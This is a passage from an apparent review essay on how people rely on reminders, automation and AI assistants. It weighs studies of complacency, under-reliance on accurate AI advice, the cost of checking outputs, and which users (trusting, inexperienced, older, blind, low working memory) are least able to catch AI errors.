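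Blood pressure is a much better measure than a patient's impression that the messages helped, but it does not show that the messages worked by making up for poor memory. In some trials the messages came only every two weeks, too seldom to remind someone to take a daily pill. They may have worked partly by persuading people that the medicine was important.

### Whether reminders prevent practice

Fellers's 2024 dissertation also contains the most direct challenge to the comparison with glasses. If people could learn to remember by practising, a reminder might keep them from learning. Fellers and his supervisor, Benjamin Storm, published two of the dissertation's experiments in 2026. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports their conclusion that reminders "are not cognitively neutral".

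In the first, students categorised words or rated how attractive things were, and had to press the space bar when a word met either of two rules, such as having three syllables or a double letter. Each student did this once with no reminders and once with a reminder for one rule, which showed the relevant words in bold and underlined. In a second phase, they followed the same rules knowing they would get no reminders.

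Students responded to 93% of the words that had reminders, compared with about half for students working from memory. Once the reminders stopped, students did worse on the rule they had used reminders for than on a rule they had followed from memory. The table shows this result and two variations.

| Experiment | Responses after having reminders | Responses after practising without them |
|---|---|---|
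| Two rules (108 students) | 24% | 39% |
| Four rules, reminders for two (116 students) | 26% | 29% |
| Two rules, reminders that also said what to do (123 students) | 27% | 37% |

The difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. Fellers suggests that the more complicated instructions may have led students to keep watching for all four rules themselves. The last row shows one of two groups in an experiment. The other group's results almost exactly match the first row and may come from the same students, so the last row is the more useful replication.

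Reminders evidently displace some practice, but the students missed practice only at spotting words with three syllables, a much narrower skill than memory in general. Practice seems to have slowed a decline rather than made anyone better. Students without reminders responded to about half of the words in the first phase and to under 40% in the second, where the words came half as often and the students were probably tired. Setionago quotes the researchers as saying that reminders can undermine the practice needed for "durable, internal memory skills", but the experiments lasted a single session and could not show whether any skill was durable.

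The students also did better overall with reminders. Each phase had five words for each rule. In the first experiment, students with reminders responded on average to about 4.7 of the five in the first phase and 1.2 in the second, or 5.9 out of ten. Students without them responded to about 4.5 out of ten. The second phase had twice as many trials as the first. If the later loss had continued at the same rate, the period without reminders would have had to last more than five times as long as the period with them to leave students worse off overall. Reminders are therefore worth using for someone who can keep using them.

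The greater danger is a reminder that fails without warning. At the end of the first phase, Fellers showed students one more word of the kind they had been getting reminders for, this time in ordinary type. Only 10% responded, compared with 29% for the last word under the rule they were remembering on their own. Similarly, *Let it Go*, an experiment with 320 students, reports that those whose reminders had always worked stopped keeping the task in mind and gave more attention to their other work. When the reminders unexpectedly disappeared, these students did worse than students who had never had reliable reminders.

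This is the same kind of complacency that the 1993 flight simulation produced, and it leads to similar omission errors. But how much harm it does depends on how often reminders fail. At the rates in Fellers's first experiment, a student who kept trusting a reminder would do worse than a student without one only if the reminder failed more than about half the time, and few phone alarms fail that often. Missing a dose of some medicines could be far more serious than missing a word, though, so for those medicines it makes sense to have a second reminder that does not depend on the first.

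Fellers also tested whether a reminder for one task leaves more attention for others, and found that it did not. When the reminder said exactly what to do, students responded to 41% of the words for the other rule, compared with 59% when they had no reminders. An experiment described in Discover magazine found the opposite. People doing the circle task earned ten times as much for circles of one colour, and mostly used reminders for those. They remembered more of the low-value circles, for which they had set no reminders. One difference is that these people chose what to set reminders for, while Fellers chose for his students. A person with little attention to spare can rely on a reminder for the task it covers, but perhaps not for help with anything else.

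### Teenagers who struggle to plan and finish work

Reminders help people carry out a plan they already have. AI can also make the plan or do the work. That may appeal especially to people who have trouble with executive functioning, the mental processes people use to plan, hold information in mind, resist impulses and finish what they start. Such trouble is common in people with ADHD.

Klarin, Hoff and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents’ use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork*, surveyed two groups of Swedish students. In the spring of 2023, 57 of 385 students with an average age of 14 used AI for schoolwork. Nearly a year later, 189 of 359 high-school students with an average age of 17 did. All the students completed a questionnaire about everyday difficulties with executive functioning, and teachers also rated the older group.

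Among students who used AI, those with more difficulties tended to find it more useful for completing schoolwork, though with many exceptions. The correlation was 0.44 among the younger ChatGPT users, who numbered only about 40, and 0.29 among the older users, whether the students or their teachers rated the difficulties.

These figures measure how useful students thought AI was, and students can be wrong about that. In the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had used an ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. The Swedish surveys did not test how well students worked with or without AI. The researchers found no significant link between the younger students' grades and how useful they found ChatGPT, but about 40 users are too few to rule one out.

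The details don't fit the comparison with glasses very well. If AI were making up for difficulty with planning, students who find planning hard should especially value its help with starting and organising their work. Younger students with these difficulties did find it more useful for getting started. Among older students, the difficulties had almost no relationship with how useful they found AI for starting work, and only a weak and uncertain one with how useful they found it for structuring work. Older students with more difficulties did have a slightly stronger preference for asking an AI over trying alone when schoolwork got hard.

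It is not clear what students meant by "completing" schoolwork. A student who has written most of an essay and can't face the last paragraph might ask a chatbot to help finish it, while another might hand over the whole assignment. Klarin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these uses apart, yet they conclude that students with more difficulties mainly use AI to complete assignments. Their surveys don't support that conclusion, because high-school users as a whole rated AI as more useful for starting work than for completing it, and students with more difficulties may only have rated completion somewhat higher than others did.

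Klarin and colleagues worry that students who let AI replace these abilities may fail to develop them. They surveyed each group only once, so they could not test this, but the concern is reasonable because executive functions are still maturing in adolescence. It may therefore be a mistake to treat a 14-year-old's difficulty with planning as fixed. An adult of 70 who can no longer keep track of appointments has less to lose by relying on a phone. For the teenager, much depends on whether the tool leaves them something to practise. A chatbot that breaks an essay into steps and asks which one to do first, for example, still leaves the student to write it.

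Klarin and colleagues point out that students who have difficulties with executive functioning often leave work unfinished and get poor grades, which can lead them to drop out. For such a student, the realistic alternative to an essay written with too much help may be no essay at all, which also provides little practice.

### A reminder and an answer

The best evidence that aids make up for limited memory comes from reminders, and it does not automatically apply to chatbots. A man who writes "dentist, Thursday, two o'clock" on a card is recording something he already knows. When he asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets, he gets new information that may be false. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require that a person has already endorsed the information an aid stores. In their example, Otto can safely trust his notebook without rechecking it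 because he checked the information when he wrote it down, but a chatbot user who trusts an answer in the same way may never have checked it.

Reminders and chatbot answers also fail differently. A reminder mostly fails by not appearing, which leads to an omission error. The person is then roughly where they would have been without it, or somewhat worse off if they had stopped trying to remember. A wrong answer leads to a commission error, which can leave them worse off than if they had never asked. A person may also notice a wrong time on their own appointment card because they remember something about making the appointment, but they would need to know about a drug to notice that a chatbot is wrong about it.

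Finally, lists and chatbots take over different work. A list holds information while its owner does the thinking, so the owner gets less practice at remembering. A chatbot that solves a problem takes over the reasoning, which is what students in the experiments on learning failed to learn.

Many uses of AI fall in between. For example, the woman who loses track of a long benefits form might ask a chatbot which boxes she has filled in. The chatbot is then serving as a list, and she can check its reply against the form. If she asks whether a gift from her sister counts as income, she is asking for an answer, and if it is wrong, she could lose the benefit. She might ask both questions moments apart in the same chat, and both replies might sound equally confident.

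An assistant that reads her email and adds appointments to her calendar is harder to classify. The entries look like reminders she wrote, and she may trust them as if she had, but nobody checked the dates when the assistant entered them. If she confirms each entry while the email is still in front of her, she needs only a few seconds of attention and hardly any memory, and the calendar becomes nearly as safe as Otto's notebook.

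## The case that low checking can be reasonable and that people also rely too little

Checking a calendar entry takes only a few seconds, but even that may not be worth doing if the assistant that made the entry is hardly ever wrong. Some researchers think much of the behaviour that others call complacency is reasonable for the same reason. There is also evidence of under-reliance, with experts losing accuracy because they give good advice too little weight.

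### The optimal observer

Someone watching ten gauges can look at only one at a time. The best strategy is to look most often at the gauges that change quickly or matter most, but a brief fault on one of the others may then come and go between looks. Human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not show complacency, because even an observer who divides attention perfectly will miss some. Showing complacency would require evidence that the person looked at the automation less often than an optimal observer would have.

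Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may be poor design. The quotation comes from *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

Their standard is hard to apply. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, points out that it is very difficult to define how often someone supervising an automated system should ideally check it. A person may also miss a signal for reasons unrelated to how often they look. They may look at the right moment, but the signal is faint or they want more evidence before they act.

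The 1993 flight simulation didn't compare people with an optimal observer, so we can't tell from it whether those with the steady routine watched too little or those with the alternating one watched more than was worthwhile.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for how people should divide their attention in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and worked out which had the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the claim that people with a reliable machine were right to check it less.

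When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier data, they found that participants with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time. If trust had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so the researchers doubted that complacency explained the participants' poor monitoring. Their doubt is reasonable, though people usually get better at handling several tasks at once with practice, and this improvement could have hidden some growing complacency.

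### The dispute over the word

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned whether complacency explains anything. They treat it as a folk model, an everyday idea used as if it were a scientific one. They argue that people who use it replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things they could measure. SKYbrary lists some of the replacements, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). Dekker and Hollnagel add that no evidence can prove such a model wrong, and that people easily apply it to situations it does not fit.

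British railway investigators provide an example of how the term "complacency" is stretched. According to Aerossurance, they reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, more than any other. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along the line after lunch without having the trains stopped. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. But they had also made the walk safely earlier without stopping the trains, and they assumed it would be safe again. That explanation is more useful than the label, and it doesn't involve monitoring a machine.

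In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance, so evidence can show claims about them to be false.

Complacency is not one of the three, so a reader could accept the reply and still think complacency is a poor term. But the reply does help with the circular reasoning. If researchers can measure trust separately, they don't have to infer it from the missed failure, and they can test whether people who trust a machine more also check it less.

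Researchers are still arguing over Dekker and Hollnagel's critique. De Winter and Eisma cited it in 2024 in an article on the decline of human factors as a discipline. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" it. They cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that used them, with an average correlation of 0.46. This is decent support for situation awareness, but claims about complacency need separate evidence.

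Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is fair when applied to accident reports that cite complacency without explaining further. It is weaker against experiments that record where people look and which failures they miss, because Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying how people perform rather than guessing at states of mind, and those experiments largely do this.

### When a check is worth its cost

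Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, describes an operator who weighs the lower workload of checking less against the risk that the automation will fail. For a single decision about whether to check, a simple rule expresses this trade-off. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is the part that the check fails to catch, p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The difference between the two gives the rule.

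Suppose an assistant gets 2% of calendar entries wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error leads to a wasted trip and a new booking that together take 100 minutes. Checking an entry then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes on average. This is more than the check takes if the email is still open and checking takes one minute, but less if the person has to search for the email and checking takes three.

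Limited attention raises c for someone who loses their place and has to start again, and lowers d for someone who reads "Tuesday" and "Thursday" as the same word. The table shows the results for 100 entries, two of which are wrong.

| | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| One-minute check that catches 80% | 100 | 0.4 | 140 |
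| Three-minute check that catches 80% | 300 | 0.4 | 340 |
| Three-minute check that catches 50% | 300 | 1 | 400 |

A person who can check in one minute should do so. A person in the last row should not, even if told to be more careful, because checking everything would add 200 minutes and double their losses. Not checking is their best option, but it still leaves them with five times as many uncaught errors as the person who checks quickly, and they lose more time overall.

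Whether they should check also depends on the stakes. If a missed appointment meant losing 400 minutes, even their poor check would be worth four minutes, so they should do the check.

Under this rule, some failures to check are still unreasonable. The Royal Majesty's GPS had worked well for three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours. Suppose it could be expected to fail unnoticed once in that time, causing a $7 million loss. If comparing it with the ship's second receiver every hour would have caught 80% of such failures, each comparison was worth nearly $200 and would have taken about a minute. The officers could not have known these figures, but they knew they were in charge of a passenger ship. The driver in San Antonio could also have checked easily by continuing to look at the road.

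The chance of error, p, is the hardest number to know in practice, because people who rarely check see few of the aid's errors. It also varies between outputs. An assistant may copy dates from a dentist's standard email almost perfectly but do badly with a long family discussion about moving lunch. In that case, it makes sense to check only the second kind of output.

The rule also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct output. When 98 of every 100 entries are correct, a person whose checking led them to change 2% of the correct ones would introduce about two errors while catching 1.6. The experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

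### Experts who give AI too little weight

Rejecting good advice can cause more mistakes than following bad advice when the adviser is usually right. If an AI answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user who accepts four of its five wrong answers and rejects a tenth of its right ones makes 13 or 14 mistakes. Nine or ten of those come from rejecting right answers, and the user would have made only five mistakes by accepting every answer.

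Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem among 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI's probability estimate for each disease, and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

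The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while showing them the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Their accuracy rose when the AI's estimates were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

Extra information should not make anyone less accurate on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading and wrongly treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

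The second mistake is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the probability to 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 30%. Its estimate adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will count the shadow twice and arrive at about 62%, making the disease seem more likely than not.

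According to Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, radiologists whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still do better with it than without it, but double counting can make them do worse. So telling radiologists to trust the AI more might not help. In the example, a radiologist who counted the AI's evidence at half strength would arrive at about 46%, which is closer to the right answer than 62%. The researchers found that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are better left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate.

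In a related study, an AI gave fact-checkers a probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it put the probability at 95%. Krass (2025) reports these findings in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, from an interview with Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies.

If a 95% estimate is accurate, the odds are 19 to 1 that the statement is true. To justify overriding it, a fact-checker needs separate evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear if the statement is false as if it is true. A vague feeling that something is off is rarely that strong. Moehring attributes most of the fact-checkers' error to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists valued their own information about correctly but undervalued the AI's.

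These results are compatible with the experiments in which people followed planted errors. Someone who moves halfway towards every piece of advice moves too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. Experiments with many planted errors will therefore mostly reveal over-reliance, while those with an accurate AI will mostly reveal under-reliance. In the earlier study of an AI decision aid, members of the public and West Point cadets rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

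Low use of an aid is weaker evidence of under-reliance, because the aid may be too unreliable to justify more use. Students made only limited use of the automatic sorting system in Victor Riley's experiments. But according to Gawron, Riley varied the system's reliability between 90% and 50%, and a system that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than guessing.

Both of Moehring's studies also used AI that outputs a probability, which let researchers calculate how much weight people should have given it. Moehring told Krass that generative AI has no natural benchmark of this kind. This makes it harder to tell whether people give a chatbot too little weight.

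### Using AI where it saves no time

The defence of low checking assumes that people can judge the trade-offs fairly well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In three experiments with 2,691 participants, the researchers studied when people use a chatbot for small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each task had an easy version and a harder one, and all took less than five minutes.

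In the first experiment, people could choose whether to use GPT-4o. They used it on 47% of the tasks, while a separate group had predicted that they would use it on 33%. On the easy versions, actual use was 38% and predicted use was 20%. For five tasks, including the sum, only about 2% of people on average said they would want AI, but when other people did these tasks, between 21% and 54% used it.

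In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to work with the chatbot or alone. Another group predicted how long each would take.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Using the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but thought the chatbot would be twice as fast as it was. The small time saving from using the chatbot could be due to chance, and on the easy tasks, people took ten seconds longer with it than those without it. Chatbot users spent much of their time writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions.

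Yu and colleagues describe such use as inefficient, but their evidence on effort is mixed. In the second experiment, people with the chatbot rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people working alone, although the reduction was smaller than expected. In the other two experiments, chatbot users reported slightly more effort than non-users. However, participants in those experiments chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did may have found the tasks harder to begin with. The second experiment provides stronger evidence because it assigned people at random. A person who is tired or easily distracted might sensibly accept taking a few seconds longer to reduce their effort.

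Experience with the chatbot did not correct people's expectations. In the third experiment, people who had to do their first two tasks with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. The chatbot group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This may be little more than habit within a single session, and Yu and colleagues did not follow anyone for longer.

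None of this is over-reliance in the strict sense, since the chatbot adds 27 and 56 correctly. Some participants used it only to double-check their own answer or out of curiosity. Paid volunteers in an online survey may also care less about ten seconds than someone in a hurry. But if people misjudge the time a chatbot saves by this much, they may also misjudge how often it is wrong or how long it would take to check, and whether checking less is reasonable depends on both.

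## Are the users who depend most the least able to catch errors?

A user who rarely checks can still catch an AI's mistake if they know the subject or have a quick way to confirm the answer. Critics of AI assistance worry that the people who depend on it most have neither advantage. The evidence for this is fairly good for people who trust AI a great deal and for people who know too little to judge an answer, but much weaker for people with poor memories and for older people.

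### Trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

After solving their puzzles, Shaw and Nave's participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to.

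These effects were large. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average, or higher than about five people in six, had 3.47 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. Someone whose fluid intelligence was one standard deviation above average had 0.23 times the average person's odds. If an average person followed 80% of the wrong answers they looked up, the more trusting person would follow about 93%, and the person with higher fluid intelligence about 48%.

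People who enjoyed thinking solved more of the puzzles that the chatbot got wrong. But when they consulted it, they were not significantly less likely than others to follow its wrong answers. They seem to have done better partly because they consulted it less often.

In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot. But that analysis combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. More intelligent people should follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so the two effects could cancel out. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, people with higher fluid intelligence were again less likely to surrender, meaning to accept a wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The odds of surrendering were 0.37 times as high for each standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence, compared with 4.36 times for trust and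 0.46 times for enjoyment of thinking. This measure partly reflects who could solve the puzzle at all.

In the second experiment, people who opened the chatbot at least twice scored about the same on the intelligence test as the rest, with an average of 6.12 questions right compared with 6.16. The heavier users trusted AI more, so they saw more of its errors and were more willing to believe them.

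Trust may partly result from following the chatbot. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and most had not learned which answers were wrong. Someone who had just accepted several plausible answers might well report more trust than they felt at the start.

Other studies also connect attitudes with reliance, though less strongly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice on a classification task were more likely to trust AI in healthcare. The correlation was 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in how much biased advice people accepted. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to tell food facts from myths. Those who tended to leave decisions to others sought and relied on the AI's suggestions more, and spent less time reading its explanations.

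More thoughtful people may not always be better at catching errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's plans and drafts contained errors. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate. Participants overall judged flawed outputs more accurately than sound ones, which suggests that they often objected to sound work. Perhaps the more open-minded participants looked harder for faults and mistook sound work for flawed work.

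### Predicting who will be complacent

Researchers have long tried to identify complacent people in advance. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about people's attitudes to everyday automation such as cruise control. Scores correlate only modestly with how well people monitor a machine. The scale can therefore be useful for comparing large groups, but an employer who used it to choose operators would misjudge many of them.

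The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) compared what 17 military aviators said about trust with how they used automation in a flight simulation. It concluded that questionnaires alone cannot predict use. This is probably true, but the study is weak evidence for it. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest one would usually have gone undetected.

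### Working memory and attention

To catch an aid's error, a person may have to keep its recommendation in mind while working out their own answer. Remembering that the aid has been wrong before also helps. Both should be harder for someone with low working memory capacity.

Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2016), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, tested this with aids that did varying amounts of the work. When the aid was wrong, people performed worse if it did more of the work. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more. This is the clearest evidence that they are more vulnerable, but it doesn't show why. Telling them to be more careful would help if they checked less than others did, but not if they checked as much and still failed to work out the right answer.

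*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), a master's thesis from the same period, found no such link. In the experiment, 46 students and 44 people aged 65 to 75 had to find the friendly and enemy units closest to each other on a grid while also watching for a call sign. One version of an automated aid listed the distances for all nine possible pairs, and another showed only the three best. Both versions were right in 80% of trials. Leidheiser treated people as complacent if they did well when the aid was right and badly when it was wrong.

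Working memory capacity did not predict complacency. Both age groups were more complacent with the list of three, even though it put less demand on memory. If overloaded memory were the main cause, the longer list should have produced more complacency. More likely, a short list with the best answer at the top makes it easy to take that answer and move on. A chatbot's reply resembles the short list more than the long one.

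Other evidence on memory is less direct. Leidheiser describes a 2010 study by de Visser and colleagues in which people with higher working memory capacity did better at a drone task with automation. The trade magazine EHS Today reports research linking working memory and sustained attention to "cognitive lock-up", in which an operator is so absorbed in one failure that they neglect others. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* reports that, among 100 adults tested, those with one version of a gene affecting brain chemistry made better decisions with an imperfect aid. The researchers suspected that working memory explained the difference but had not measured it. Many findings about single genes and behaviour from samples this small have failed to replicate, so this one deserves little weight.

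There is better evidence that anyone catches fewer errors when they have too much to do. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Everyone worked under both low and high workload, and they were worse at detecting the automation's failures when workload was high. Differences in personality or ability can't explain this, because the same people worked under both conditions.

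A workload that is comfortable for most people could be too high for someone with less attention to spare. It is therefore reasonable to expect people with ADHD or early dementia to miss more errors, but these experiments were not designed to study either group. Shaw and Nave list neurotypicality among the traits that future research should examine. Students with below-average working memory are a poor substitute for these groups, because a diagnosis may change how people use a tool as well as how much they can remember. For example, someone with ADHD may forget to check a calendar entry, or may check it twice because they have missed appointments before.

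To find out, researchers would need to give people with and without such conditions the same aid, containing known errors, and count how many errors each person caught. They would also need to test everyone on the same questions without the aid, to tell whether a person who missed an error had trusted the aid too much or found the question too hard.

### Older users

Findings conflict on whether older adults are more complacent. Leidheiser describes a medication-management experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) in which older adults depended on an imperfect aid more than younger adults did. His own experiment found no significant difference in complacency between the age groups. Earlier research had found older adults more complacent only under very high workload.

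Workload could explain the conflict. Older adults may monitor an aid as well as younger ones until the task uses up their attention, which happens sooner for them. That would be a disadvantage for someone sorting out eight prescriptions while looking after a sick spouse, but it would not mean older people are careless in general.

Older people may be more sceptical of AI advice in some settings. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* found that people became less likely to rely on an AI's advice as they got older, by about 0.36 percentage points per year of age, which would make a 60-year-old about 11 points less likely to rely on it than a 30-year-old. People also relied on the advice less when they were confident in their own first answer. These figures combine good and bad advice, so older people may have rejected more of both. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot,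 cites earlier research in which clinicians' age made no significant difference to whether they detected an AI's inaccuracies.

### What experience protects against

The evidence that experience helps users catch errors is clearer than the evidence for youth or a good memory. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The supposed AI suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings.

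| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners performed almost the same as veterans when the suggestions were correct, but they caught less than half as many of the wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would see no reason to worry about its beginners.

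The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so beginners might have rated many of the same mammograms wrongly on their own. But lack of skill does not fully explain their errors, because beginners were also more likely than the other two groups to follow the AI's suggestions when these put a mammogram in too high a category.

A pilot study published in July 2026 compared the same readers with and without AI, though it did not compare them by level of experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues had ten professional mammography readers examine a set of cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

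Eye tracking only partly explains why readers missed these cancers. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers using it fixed their gaze on parts of the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These differences look too small to account for so many missed cancers. Readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, much as people in the flight simulations missed faults on gauges right in front of them.

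The AI's false alarms did no such harm. Of the cases in which it wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. Similarly, people viewing Foroughi and colleagues' displays failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In Matzen and colleagues' letter search, too, a wrong box did less harm than a missing one.

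The mammography results come from only ten readers, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would accept. All the readers worked without AI first and with it six weeks later, so something else might have changed in between. If anything, having seen the cases before should have helped them.

### Tutors and lay people

Experienced users may also catch more errors simply because they follow less advice of any kind. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than ability. They did this without AI and with four versions of AI help, some with explanations. The AI was right on 80% of the questions. The table averages the results for the four versions.

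| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| Mistakes where the AI was right | 18% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as over-reliance by novices and under-reliance by experts. The third row exaggerates both groups' over-reliance, because the AI tended to be wrong on hard questions. Without AI advice, tutors got 52% of those questions wrong and lay people 54%. So bad advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 18 percentage points and the lay people's by about 26.

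It is also doubtful that expertise explains the difference, since the tutors were no better than the lay people at judging praise on their own, though they may have felt like experts. The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, which were four times as common. The groups differed in age as well as training, with the tutors averaging 22 and the lay people 39.

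The radiologists' results are more encouraging about expertise. The most experienced radiologists did better than the others when the AI's suggestions were wrong and no worse when they were right. They were therefore better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which a general suspicion of AI does not achieve.

### People with no easy way to check

Some people can't easily catch errors, however attentive or knowledgeable they are. For example, a blind man might photograph a medicine bottle and hear from an AI app that each tablet contains 10 milligrams. A sighted person could check the label at a glance, but the blind man can't see whether it reads 10 or 100.

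He can still check the reading by taking another photograph from a different angle, trying a different app, comparing the tablets' size and shape with the ones he usually takes, or asking a sighted person or a pharmacist. But if a curved label hides the last zero in both photographs, the app may read "10" twice. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same weakness. The pharmacist is a much better check because she has her own record of the prescription, but asking her takes longer and means depending on someone else.

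A user who cannot see a label takes longer to check an app's reading of it and is less likely to catch an error. He might therefore reasonably accept the app's description of a greeting card without checking, but he should not accept its reading of a dose that way. A low rate of checking would be weak evidence that he is complacent.

Interviews can show which of these methods blind people use, but not how often the methods work, because people can't report errors they never noticed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors in descriptions and let participants check them as they would at home. They would also need to consider what people do without the app, since one that reads labels correctly 98 times in 100 may still be safer than telling bottles apart by feel.

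A sighted patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction could check the reply against a leaflet, but is unlikely to do so unless something seems wrong.

### Why the direction of cause matters

Heavy users seem to accept more advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who often used generative AI in daily life relied more on its advice during the experiment, although they did not ask for it more often. This could mean that regular use makes people stop checking.

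Using a chatbot probably does make people less able to catch its errors, at least to some extent. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, four right answers were enough to make most students accept a chatbot's first error. But the experiment covered a single session and depended on telling students the right answers, so it does not show how years of use affect someone who seldom learns whether the chatbot was right.

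The influence could also run the other way, with people who are poor at checking choosing to use AI more. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people with less control over their attention preferred higher levels of automation. The experiment's automation did not cause their weaker attention control, since the preference was about how much of it to use. The people in Mei and colleagues' study who liked to leave decisions to others may also have had that habit before they used a chatbot.

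Something else could also cause both heavy use and infrequent checking. A nurse with too many patients may use AI often and rarely check it because she has no time, but she might check it carefully on a quiet day. Another person may use a chatbot often and rarely check it because it has proved reliable for the questions they ask, in which case the correlation would reflect good judgement.

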